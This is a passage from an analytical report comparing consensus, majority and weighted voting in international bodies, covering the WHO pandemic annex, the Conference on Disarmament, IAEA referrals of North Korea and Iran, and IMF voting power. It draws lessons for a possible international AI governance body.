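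If a holdout bargains against all the other members acting together, each round lasts a week, and both sides lose 2 percent a week, they split the gain about evenly. In an emergency, the others might lose 20 percent a week while the holdout, which is less exposed to the danger, still loses 2 percent. The holdout then gets 93 percent of the gain if it proposes first and 91 percent if it does not. Consensus therefore makes the other members give up the most in a fast emergency, and what they give up goes mostly to the member least exposed to the danger.

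The option of falling back on a majority vote limits what a holdout can demand. If the others could outvote it and still secure 70 percent of the gain, they would not settle for less, so the holdout could get at most 30 percent. But this works only if the measure is useful without the holdout's cooperation. A state that hosts a leading AI laboratory would therefore keep most of its bargaining power under majority voting.

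### Why bodies with a vote still avoid using it

Many organisations that could vote try for consensus first. The UN General Assembly adopts about three quarters of its resolutions without a vote, according to Lockwood Payton's *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (2010). She found 18 organisations whose founding rules provide for both consensus and a formal vote, and nearly all of them tell members to attempt consensus first. She argues that members who expect to lose a vote ask for consensus, whether they are weak or strong. Developing countries want it where votes are weighted by economic size, as at the IMF, and rich countries want it where each state has one vote and they are outnumbered.

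The UN conference on the law of the sea, which began in 1973, fits this account. Developing countries made up well over two thirds of the delegations and preferred majority voting. They accepted consensus because the industrial powers, which had the ships and the deep-sea mining technology, would not negotiate otherwise. Under a "gentleman's agreement" of 1974, the conference could vote on a text only after deciding that it had exhausted all efforts at consensus.

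Lockwood Payton's statistics are weaker evidence than this example. At least one major power helped found 78 percent of the 18 organisations, compared with 59 percent of the organisations that had only a voting rule. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. She also took the rules from founding charters, so she misses bodies such as the General Assembly, where consensus developed as a habit.

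Gould tested six explanations on the larger dataset.

| Why a body might choose consensus | What Gould measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful states prefer it | US membership | No significant effect |
| It is practical in small bodies | Number of founding members | Larger bodies use it more |
| It is a European custom | Western European regional bodies | They use it less |
| It protects the biggest contributors | Banks and funds | They use it less |
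| Neighbours want wide support | Regional bodies | No significant effect |
| It gives democratic politicians cover | How democratic the founders are | More democratic founders use it more |

The data supported only the last explanation. The estimated probability of consensus rises from 39 percent when the founders are on average slightly autocratic to 62 percent when they are highly democratic, though the effect is only marginally significant when the model also accounts for banks and funds. Gould argues that democratic governments like consensus because it leaves no public record of who voted for what, so ministers can compromise abroad without answering for it at home. The data don't record what the founders wanted, so secrecy is one of several possible reasons. Democracies may also find it easier to agree with one another.

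The finding on size matters more for emergencies. Blake and Payton found that unanimity becomes rarer as membership grows, while Gould found that consensus becomes more common in most versions of her model. This difference makes more sense if most governments in a large body keep quiet on most subjects. It would be very odd if consensus were simply unanimity under another name.

Some of them may keep quiet because they have little choice. Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, argues that powerful states in the GATT and WTO invisibly weight the consensus process by using their economic power outside the rules. In his account, members launch trade rounds by bargaining within the rules, with fairly even results, but conclude them by bargaining from power, with uneven results. Powerful states also learn from the procedure what weaker states will accept, and it makes the outcome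 look legitimate.

The Uruguay Round, which ran from 1986 to 1994, shows both stages. A group of five developing countries and middle powers blocked its launch until the United States, the European Community and Japan put subjects it wanted on the agenda. At the end, the United States and the European Community left the old GATT and joined the new WTO, accepting its whole package of agreements. A country that rejected the package would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets, so its formal right to object gave it little leverage. The earlier Tokyo Round fits the theory less well, since Gould reads its result as closer to what developing countries wanted.

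Steinberg's argument suggests that a state with leading AI laboratories would have two sources of leverage under consensus. It could object, like any other member, or leave and take its technology with it.

### Eighteen months on an annex

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks. They left out the details of pathogen sharing to get the rest adopted, according to BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026), and gave themselves until May 2026 to settle those details. They missed that deadline, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027.

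The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026, 542 days after the agreement's adoption, without a final text. The Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, and negotiators will meet again in January, February and March, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The dispute over one annex holds up everything members have already agreed, because no country can ratify the agreement until the annex is complete. Greenup and Morich (2025) point out in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* that 60 countries must then join before the agreement enters into force, which could take years.

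Negotiators spent little of this time meeting. The dates given by PAHO (the WHO's regional office for the Americas), BSS and Ramakrishnan add up to about 60 days of scheduled talks between early November 2025 and mid-November 2026, or roughly one day in six. Delegates need some of the gaps to consult their ministries and allies. A body in permanent session could still save a good deal of calendar time, but it could not make governments change their positions faster.

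Each side has something the other needs. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group in November, said that neither access to samples and data nor benefit-sharing could go ahead at the other's expense (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The group wants countries or regions to keep their samples and data and give access only to manufacturers that have signed a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Nearly all the regional blocs that spoke in September had demanded contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, meanwhile warned that ideological polarisation over access could derail the whole agreement.

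The negotiators also don't all feel the same urgency. In July the WHO's Director-General told members that the next pandemic would not wait, but in September a few delegations told Ramakrishnan that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. With no pandemic under way, a delegation loses little by delaying another month, and it may get a better text.

The consensus rule is at most partly to blame for the 542 days. The WHO's constitution lets its Assembly adopt agreements by a two-thirds majority, and a vote did help in May 2025. Slovakia demanded one, a committee approved the Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. A vote could deal with one reluctant state, but it would do much less for the annex, because a majority that outvoted the countries where the vaccine makers are based would have few vaccines to share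 under the annex's rules.

### Thirty years in the Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva decides both procedure and treaties by consensus, and its 65 members cannot resort to a vote if they disagree. They must also agree on a new programme of work every year. The Conference spent more than two years negotiating a treaty banning nuclear tests, but India blocked it in August 1996, and the Conference has not concluded a treaty since.

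The Conference on Disarmament came closest to resuming negotiations in May 2009, when members adopted a programme that included talks on ending the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Pakistan let the programme through but then refused to agree on the arrangements for carrying it out, and the talks never began. Pakistan objected that a ban on future production would lock in India's larger stocks. China had also held out in the early 2000s, when it insisted on parallel talks about weapons in space, which the United States opposed.

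Because procedural decisions also need consensus, a state can stop a negotiation before there is a draft text. It does not have to explain its objection to a particular article, and other states cannot offer to change one. Meanwhile, India and Pakistan have kept producing material for weapons.

Other states have sometimes overcome a block by taking the text to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt it by vote. Australia did this with the test-ban text, and the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3 within weeks of India's refusal. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty on 28 March 2013 at a separate UN conference that also required consensus, and the Assembly adopted it by vote five days later, on 2 April.

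Bypassing consensus produces a text quickly, but it does not win over the state that objected. The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. India, one of the 44, has never signed, and after thirty years the treaty is still not in force. The Arms Trade Treaty did not need ratification by its three opponents and took effect in 2014. An AI body that could bypass consensus in a similar way could adopt common testing standards over one state's objection, but this would not let it stop the release of a model that the objecting state was determined to allow.

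### Whether members obey what they have agreed

Supporters of consensus can accept most of this and reply that a slow decision that states carry out is better than a quick one they ignore. The legal scholar Stephen Zamora wrote in 1980 that how organisations make decisions directly affects whether members follow them. Gould quotes this view, but it is an assertion, not a measurement. Maggi and Morelli's model gives a reason to believe it, since members can block decisions they don't want to carry out.

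The law of the sea conference sought consensus for years before adopting its convention by vote in 1982. The United States voted against it and has never joined. The use of a vote may not be the reason, since Washington objected to the rules on deep-sea mining. A longer search for consensus might have produced a weaker convention or none at all.

A simple comparison of compliance rates would also make consensus look better than it is. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway. Consensus will tend to produce such treaties because it lets any member strike out a demanding obligation.

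The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that consensus need not produce a weak treaty. The Conference on Disarmament agreed on it by consensus in 1992, after more than a decade of work. It bans a whole class of weapons and subjects its members to intrusive inspections. It now has 193 parties, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared. Syria used chemical weapons even after joining, but few treaties adopted under any decision rule have imposed such demanding obligations and achieved so much compliance.

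Consensus also spares governments from going on record as having lost. In 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely. The treaty required only a majority, and most parties were in favour. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala, nevertheless arranged for the parties to extend it without a vote, alongside a resolution that Arab states wanted on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The decision came 24 days into the conference, although the treaty had set the timing 25 years earlier.

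## Majority voting in an elected council: the IAEA Board

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the IAEA checks that they keep the promise. Each of these states signs a safeguards agreement, agreeing to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors verify the declaration. If inspectors suspect a breach, the 35 members of the Board of Governors decide how to respond, and none of them has a veto.

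### Seats and majorities

The IAEA's Statute divides the world into eight areas. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member in any area that has none of the ten. The General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, fills the 22 elected seats. Twenty are assigned by regional quota, from five for Latin America to one for the Far East, and the other two can go to different areas in Africa, Asia and the Pacific. Elected members serve two years and must then step down for a term, but the Board can designate the same advanced states every year.

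The quotas exist because majority elections once shut out a region. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes a gentleman's agreement among the Statute's negotiators that Africa and the Middle East would get two elected seats. At the first election, in 1957, the General Conference gave them one. In 1961 it approved an amendment guaranteeing the area three seats, but again elected no African state at the same session. The guarantee took effect in 1963. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union complained that the Western powers and their allies had an "automatic voting majority" on the Board, and wanted to divide the seats equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries.

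Changing the Board's composition takes a two-thirds vote of the General Conference and then acceptance by two thirds of all members. Members adopted a further enlargement in 1999, but it is still not in force.

Each member of the Board has one vote. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require a two-thirds majority for the budget, the appointment of the Director General, changes to the rules, and reopening a question the Board has recently settled. Nearly everything else, including a finding that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, needs only a simple majority of the votes cast. Abstentions do not count, and a tie defeats the proposal.

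People who follow the Board closely sometimes misstate its voting requirement. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, gives it as two thirds of the 35-nation Board. That would be 24 votes, but the resolution described in the brief passed with 23.

A large minority can also stop a vote by staying away, because a quorum requires 24 governors. According to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), three members voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, eight abstained, and another could not vote because it owed the agency money. If all twelve had stayed away, the remaining 23 would have been one short of a quorum. A boycott would be a drastic step for a state that only wanted to abstain, because it would also hold up the Board's ordinary work.

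The Board can also meet quickly. It generally holds five regular meetings a year, but any member can ask for another on 72 hours' notice, and the chair can waive the notice in exceptional circumstances. Sponsors have good reason to wait until they know they have enough votes, because they cannot bring back a rejected proposal for four months unless two thirds of those voting agree.

### From a suspicion to the Security Council

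Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy it at once and must report it to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Statute sets no deadline for the Board to report a breach, and in both Iranian cases the Board used that freedom to vote on the finding first and on reporting it later.

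The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of equipment and material, and recommend that the General Conference suspend the state, which takes a two-thirds vote of the Conference. A state that can already enrich its own uranium has little to fear from any of these. Only the Security Council can impose UN sanctions, which need nine of its 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

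### North Korea: a referral in 51 days

North Korea declared its nuclear material to the IAEA on 4 May 1992, including about 90 grams of plutonium that it said it had separated in a single run. The inspectors' samples indicated several runs, so there was probably more plutonium than North Korea had declared. On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked to inspect two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation, and North Korea refused. On 25 February, after seeing American satellite photographs of the sites, the Board gave North Korea a month to let the inspectors in. Fifteen days later North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

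On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to find North Korea in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. This was 51 days after Blix's request, and the Board spent most of that time waiting for its own deadline to pass.

Despite the speed, the inspection that Blix had asked for at the two sites never took place. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the treaty, and in June North Korea suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. A year later the Board cut off most technical assistance to North Korea, which left the IAEA three days later. In October 1994 North Korea froze its plutonium production under a deal with the United States, in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors.

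### Iran, from 2002 to 2006

An Iranian exile group revealed two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak, on 14 August 2002. By 10 November 2003 the IAEA had established that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years. The United States wanted the Board to find Iran in non-compliance. But Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and the Board settled by consensus on a resolution that criticized Iran without finding it in non-compliance.

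The Board made the finding on 24 September 2005, after Iran had restarted uranium conversion, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, including those of Russia and China. It put off the report to the Security Council. At the end of January 2006, Russia and China agreed to support a report on condition that the Council wait until March to act on it. On 4 February the Board voted for the report by 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions. The Council told Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when Iran did not, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. The first sanctions came in December, 322 days after the Board's vote.

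### Iran, from 2019 to 2026

The latest dispute began when inspectors found uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. The Board passed five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 calling on Iran to cooperate, and then had the Director General, Rafael Grossi, write a comprehensive report. Grossi delivered it on 31 May 2025 and concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, all part of a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The agency could not tell whether Iran had used up the material or was still hiding it.

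On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) gives the vote as 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), put off any decision on the timing and content of the report to the Security Council. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

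The Board's June 2026 resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dates the finding to 12 June 2025. The Arms Control Association mistakenly dates it to June 2026 and presents it as the result of Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites. That refusal could not have caused the finding, which came before the strikes and concerned much older sites.

Over the following year the Board returned to the matter repeatedly without reporting Iran to the UN Security Council. In November 2025 it voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information about Iran's enriched uranium, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). In June 2026 it repeated its demands by 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran, according to The Jerusalem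 Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

### Where the time went

| Case | Gathering evidence | From evidence to referral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992–93 | 281 days, from its declaration to Blix's request | 51 days | 332 days |
| Iran, 2002–06 | 453 days, from the exiles' disclosure to the November 2003 report | 817 days (684 to the finding, 133 more to the referral) | 1,270 days |
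| Iran, 2020–26 | 1,807 days, from the Board's first resolution to the May 2025 report | 466 days (12 to the finding, 454 more to the referral) | 2,273 days |

The division is rough, because inspectors kept learning things after each of these reports. Still, the voting rule accounts for very little of the time in the right-hand columns. In June 2025 the Board took only 12 days to go from a report to a finding, and the resolution would have passed by 19 to 14 even if all 11 abstaining members had voted no. Nobody put a referral to the vote that day, and some of the 19 may have supported the finding only because the referral was to come later. But to defeat a referral, opponents would have needed all 11 abstainers and three of the 19 to vote against it.

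The sponsors chose to wait. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States list successive meetings from June 2025 to June 2026 at which the Board put off its report to give Iran a chance to change course. They concluded that waiting had not improved Iran's cooperation. The earlier wait was easier to defend because Iran suspended enrichment for part of it.

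Waiting may also have increased support, which rose from 19 votes to 23. But about half of the elected seats change hands every autumn, so some of the increase could reflect new members. Burkina Faso, for example, voted against the finding in June 2025, while Niger was the African state that voted no in 2026.

The suspected state also controls much of the evidence, and it can slow an investigation more than any voting rule would. Iran left the agency's questions about the traces unanswered for six years. In June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate was itself a breach, although the agency had not shown that Iran had diverted material to weapons. An AI body would also struggle to get evidence if it depended on laboratories that could refuse to let testers examine a model.

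Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), objects to this approach in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, arguing that Article XII.C requires credible and verifiable evidence of a breach and that the agency has never reported the diversion of even one gram of nuclear material. If the Board accepted that standard, a state could prevent any finding by hiding the evidence. The Board's approach also has a drawback, because a government that has lost its old records looks the same as one that is concealing them. The approach is easier to justify when the state has a clear duty to keep records and give access, as Iran does under its safeguards agreement.

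### What the vote could not do

A referral has no effect on sanctions until the Security Council acts on it. The day after the September vote, Western members of the Council called for the full revival of the committee that oversees UN sanctions on Iran, which had returned in 2025. The committee had no chair and no panel of experts. Russia and China opposed the revival, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Russia's envoy said Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances".

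Earlier referrals show how much depends on the states that hold vetoes.

| Referral | For–against–abstaining | Russia and China on the Board | Response of the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | 28–2–4 | Russia for, China against | Asked North Korea to reconsider, without sanctions |
| North Korea, February 2003 | 31–0–2 | China for, Russia abstained | No resolution until 2006, after missile tests |
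| Iran, February 2006 | 27–3–5 | Both for | Demands in July, sanctions in December |
| Syria, June 2011 | 17–6–11 | Both against | No action |
| Iran, September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Both against | Dispute over existing sanctions the next day |

The largest majority, in 2003, led to nothing for three years, while a smaller one in 2006 led to sanctions within the year. Sanctions followed within a year only when both Russia and China had voted yes on the Board. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is unsurprising, since a government has little reason to oppose a referral on the Board and then support sanctions in the Security Council.

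This is discouraging for any AI body that would rely on the Council for enforcement. The companies with the most capable models are mostly American, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Either government could veto action over a model developed in its country, however many states had voted for the referral.

### Whether the votes cost the agency its inspections

By September 2026 inspectors had been shut out of Iran's bombed enrichment plants for more than a year. Before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further, and the agency has been unable to verify what became of it. In their *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), published by Iran's mission in Vienna, the three governments blame the Board, calling its June 2025 finding politically motivated and saying that it "paved the way for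 attacks" that made normal inspections impossible.

The vote probably did not cause the war, although the order of events fits that account. Israel could not have prepared such a campaign overnight, and its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024. President Trump's 60-day limit for nuclear talks with Iran also ran out on 12 June. The finding may still have made the attack easier to justify and could have affected the choice of day.

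Iran's reactions to earlier votes give a better idea of a resolution's effects when no bombing follows. After the referral of February 2006, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that had given inspectors wider access, but it let routine inspections continue. After a critical resolution in June 2022, it removed 27 of the agency's cameras. On the day of the June 2025 finding, it announced a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for its plant at Fordow, DW reported. Iran responded to each vote by reducing the agency's monitoring or speeding up its nuclear programme, but it did not end inspections.

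The much larger loss came with the war. On 2 July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council was satisfied that certain conditions were met. By then the agency had stopped its work in the country, and it withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

The November 2025 resolution did more identifiable harm. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the Board's vote prompted Iran to formally cancel the agreement. Araghchi said the United States and the three European governments had "killed" it. But the agreement was already in trouble after UN sanctions returned, and inspectors had not got back into the bombed plants under it.

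The causes are harder to separate in 2026. Inspectors had no access to any declared nuclear facility in Iran between the Board's June and September meetings, but the United States was also bombing the country again. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reported American airstrikes on the day of the June vote. Iran threatened to retaliate if the September resolution passed. Two weeks after it passed, Iran's president said the country was still willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

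### A working Board or a political one

Under a consensus rule, the Board could not have found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 or 2025, or adopted any of the referrals in the table except perhaps the one in 2003, when nobody voted no. Iran's friends on the Board could have deadlocked it like the Conference on Disarmament. The European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS, said that the Statute required the 2026 report and that the report was crucial to the Board's credibility. The report has some practical use even without sanctions. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) notes that the Board told Grossi to keep reporting before each quarterly meeting and to send those reports to the Security Council too.

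Iran, Russia and China see the Board as a technical body that one group of states has taken over. In a joint statement, they say that the referral has no legal basis and will aggravate the situation. Iran's mission in Vienna complained that the Board had adopted the resolution "nonconsensually", and its foreign ministry pointed out that roughly a third of the members had opposed it or withheld support. Najafi's most persuasive point is that the United States was at war with Iran when it proposed the resolution, and that the text did not mention the attacks. He adds that Iran has not suspended its obligations. He argues that the attacks have made safe access impossible, and that the law of treaties excuses a state from doing what has become impossible.

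The four sponsors replied in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. They accepted that the fighting had affected inspections, but said the agency saw no current technical or nuclear safety reason for inspectors to stay away and was ready to return at short notice. They also stressed that the Board had no choice about reporting non-compliance, though this argument is weaker because the sponsors had spent 454 days choosing when to do it.

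The record partly supports the charge that members vote politically, and not only Western members. In 2004 the agency reported that South Korean scientists had secretly separated a little plutonium and enriched a tiny amount of uranium to near weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. The difference in treatment is defensible, because South Korea had disclosed the work itself and the quantities were very small, but its alliance with the United States also helped. Russia and China voted to report Iran in 2006 but voted against reporting it in 2026, although inspectors knew far less about where Iran's uranium was in 2026.

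The Statute leaves the finding of non-compliance to governments, which would consider their alliances under any decision rule, so majority voting did not create these politics. Voting does show who lost, and it lets the losing side describe the result as the work of a bloc, as the Soviet Union was already doing in 1961. An AI body could separate the finding of fact from the vote on how to respond, leave the finding to technical staff, and fix a date for reporting it. A state that disliked the finding would then have to dispute the evidence instead of the voting majority.

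## Weighted voting: the IMF

On the IAEA Board, Niger's vote against reporting Iran counted as much as the American vote in favour. At the IMF, the United States has 300 times as many votes as Niger, because the founders wanted the countries that supplied most of the money for loans to have most of the say. The IMF uses three voting thresholds for different kinds of decision, which makes it possible to compare low and high thresholds within one organisation.

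### Quotas and votes

Each of the IMF's 191 members has a quota, measured in special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that the IMF creates and values against a basket of major currencies. According to the IMF's Diriyah Guiding Principles (2026), a member's quota affects how much money it must provide, how much it can borrow, its share of any new SDRs and, together with basic votes, its voting power.

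A formula agreed in 2008 guides quota sizes. GDP counts for half of the formula, and the rest reflects a country's openness to trade and finance, the variability of its foreign income and capital flows, and its reserves. Members negotiate the actual quotas, which can stay far from the formula's results for years. China, for example, produces about 17 percent of the world's output but has 6 percent of the votes.

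Each IMF member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota (Merling, 2023), plus the same number of basic votes as every other member, currently 1,452. The United States gets 829,942 votes from its quota of about SDR 83 billion, for a total of 831,394. Tuvalu gets 25 from its quota, for a total of 1,477. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) lists the United States with 16.49 percent of all votes, Japan with 6.14, China with 6.08, Germany with 5.31, and France and the United Kingdom with 4.03 each.

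Basic votes were a concession to the tradition that states are legally equal. Because they stayed fixed while quotas grew, their share of total votes fell from over 14 percent in 1956 to 2.1 percent in 1999 (Leech, 2002, *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*). A 2008 reform package raised them and fixed their share at about 5.5 percent. The effect is small. Ethiopia, for example, has 0.06 percent of quotas and 0.09 percent of votes (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*).

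The Board of Governors, usually finance ministers or central bank governors, normally meets once a year and makes only the largest decisions. It leaves nearly everything else, including loans, to an Executive Board of 25 directors, which usually meets several times a week. The largest members each elect their own director, and the others form constituencies that share one. A director must cast all of a constituency's votes the same way, so a country that dominates its group gains influence, and the smaller members lose it. In 1999 Italy had 3.3 percent of the votes, but its director cast 4.27 percent on behalf of several Mediterranean countries. In 2020, two directors represented 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa (Bretton Woods Project 2020). The region gained a third director in 2024.

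### Three thresholds

| Threshold | Examples of decisions | Share needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the votes cast | Loans and most other business | Half of the votes cast |
| 70 percent of all votes | Interest charged on loans; suspending a member's voting rights | Just over 30 percent |
| 85 percent of all votes | Changes to quotas, new SDRs, gold sales, amendments to the charter | Just over 15 percent |

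The two higher thresholds are shares of the total voting power, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Three fifths of the members must also accept any amendment.

Without American support, a quota change would have at most 83.51 percent of the votes and would fail. Groups of other members can also block a change. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands together have 16 percent of the votes, and the ten countries that belonged to BRICS in 2025 (including China, India, Russia and Brazil) have almost 17 percent.

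The United States could not block an ordinary loan, however, even with the support of the other six members of the G7, if everyone else voted yes, because the seven together have only 41 percent of the votes. Sputnik's *金磚國家呼籲改革國際貨幣基金組織和世界銀行* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report on BRICS demands for reform, makes the common mistake of crediting Washington with a veto over any IMF decision.

Formal votes are rare. The Managing Director, who chairs the Executive Board, usually judges whether a proposal has enough support and announces a consensus. Leech argues that the weights still matter, because everyone in the room knows them and bargains accordingly.

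### Votes and power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. In the five-state AI body from the first section, A has 45 votes, B 20, E 15, C 12 and D 8. Under a simple majority, A can win with any one partner, so D's 8 votes are as useful as B's 20. The other four can win without A only if they all agree.

The Banzhaf index measures this. With five members there are 32 possible combinations of yes votes, counting the one in which nobody says yes. A member has a swing in a winning combination if the proposal would fail without it. If $\eta_i$ is the number of swings that member $i$ has, its index is its share of everyone's swings:

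$$\beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j}.$$

A has 14 swings under a simple majority. Each of the others has two, one when it joins A alone and one when it joins the other three without A. A's index is therefore 14 out of 22, or 64 percent.

The sociologist James Coleman proposed a companion measure, the power of a body to act, which is the share of all combinations of yes and no votes that pass a proposal. With $n$ members and $\omega$ winning combinations, it equals $\omega/2^n$.

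| Member | Votes | Simple majority | 70 percent | 85 percent | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 64% | 43% | 29% | 20% |
| B | 20 | 9% | 24% | 29% | 20% |
| E | 15 | 9% | 14% | 14% | 20% |
| C | 12 | 9% | 14% | 14% | 20% |
| D | 8 | 9% | 5% | 14% | 20% |
| Power of the body to act | | 50% | 28% | 13% | 3% |

Raising the threshold makes power more equal, although D loses some along the way, and makes it much harder to pass anything. A gains a veto at 70 percent but becomes less able to get proposals passed. Under a simple majority, A could make 14 of the 16 failing combinations pass by voting yes, compared with only four of 28 at 85 percent.

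The American plan of 1943 for the IMF required four fifths of the votes for major decisions. The United States was due to hold about a third of the votes, so this rule would have given it a veto. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation and preferred simple majorities, warned that small groups could use the same rule to block American proposals. The Americans got their way, and in 1969 members raised the threshold to 85 percent so that the United States could reduce its contribution without losing its veto.

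Leech tested Keynes's argument on the votes of 1999, and Petróczy repeated part of the exercise with recent ones.

| Body and year | US share of votes | US power, simple majority | US power, 85 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors, 1999 (Leech) | 17.55% | 25.4% | 3.6% |
| Executive Board, 1999 (Leech) | 17.53% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
| Governors, 2025 study (Petróczy) | 16.49% | 23.3% | 2.9% |

Petróczy finds that Japan, China and Germany have the same power index as the United States at the 85 percent threshold. In Leech's figures, the Governors' power to act falls from 50 percent under a simple majority to 22 percent at a 60 percent threshold, 3 percent at a 70 percent threshold, and about one in 80,000 at an 85 percent threshold.

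Leech concludes that the IMF should decide everything by simple majority and that the United States would gain influence if it did. The one-in-80,000 figure is the first to question, because it assumes that each member is as likely to vote no as yes, independently of the others. In practice, IMF staff sound out governments and drop proposals that lack support. If each member instead favoured a proposal with probability 0.9, the proposal would have a better than 80 percent chance of reaching the 85 percent threshold, calculated with Petróczy's weights. Reynaud, Thimann and Gatarek (2007), in *Proximity and Linkages among Coalition Participants*, similarly object that the Banzhaf index treats voters as symmetric when real coalitions form among countries with close ties.

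The index also makes his advice to the United States look more compelling than it is. It gives the same value to passing a proposal as to stopping one, but a country that wrote many of the existing rules and is content with them may care much more about stopping changes.

Petróczy recommends a threshold of about 58 percent, at which American power would be 16.94 percent, close to the American share of the votes. At the IMF, changing a threshold is no easier than changing the weights, contrary to her argument, because the thresholds are in the charter, and amending the charter takes 85 percent of the votes.

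### Thirteen days for Korea

In November 1997 South Korea was running out of foreign currency as banks abroad refused to renew their loans. It asked the IMF for help on 21 November. Staff reached Seoul within days, and the government signed its letter of intent on 3 December. On 4 December, 13 days after the request, the Executive Board approved a loan of about $21 billion, then the largest in the Fund's history.

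The Board used its Emergency Financing Mechanism, adopted in 1995 after a similar crisis in Mexico. The mechanism lets staff start negotiating at once while keeping directors informed, and commits directors to consider a loan within 48 to 72 hours of receiving the papers, instead of the usual two weeks or more. It did not change anyone's votes or the voting threshold.

Despite the quick approval, Korea's reserves kept falling until 24 December, when the IMF and several governments agreed to speed up their payments and the foreign banks began to extend their loans. The IMF could lend in time, but it still needed the cooperation of banks that had no vote in its decisions and did not have to follow them.

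The IMF responded to Covid-19 in 2020 with smaller loans to many more countries. It already had two emergency facilities, dating from 2010 and 2011, which pay out in one go without a long programme of later reviews. The Board approved the first pandemic loan, to Kyrgyzstan, on 26 March 2020, fifteen days after the WHO had described the outbreak as a pandemic. On 6 April the Board raised the annual borrowing limit under these facilities from 50 to 100 percent of a country's quota. Around 70 countries had received emergency loans by the end of July.

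The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reviewed this effort in 2023 and credited the Fund with a fast response. It also recommended preparing special policies and procedures for global crises in advance, because staff had designed some of them under heavy pressure during the crisis.

### Sixteen months for new money, five years for new quotas

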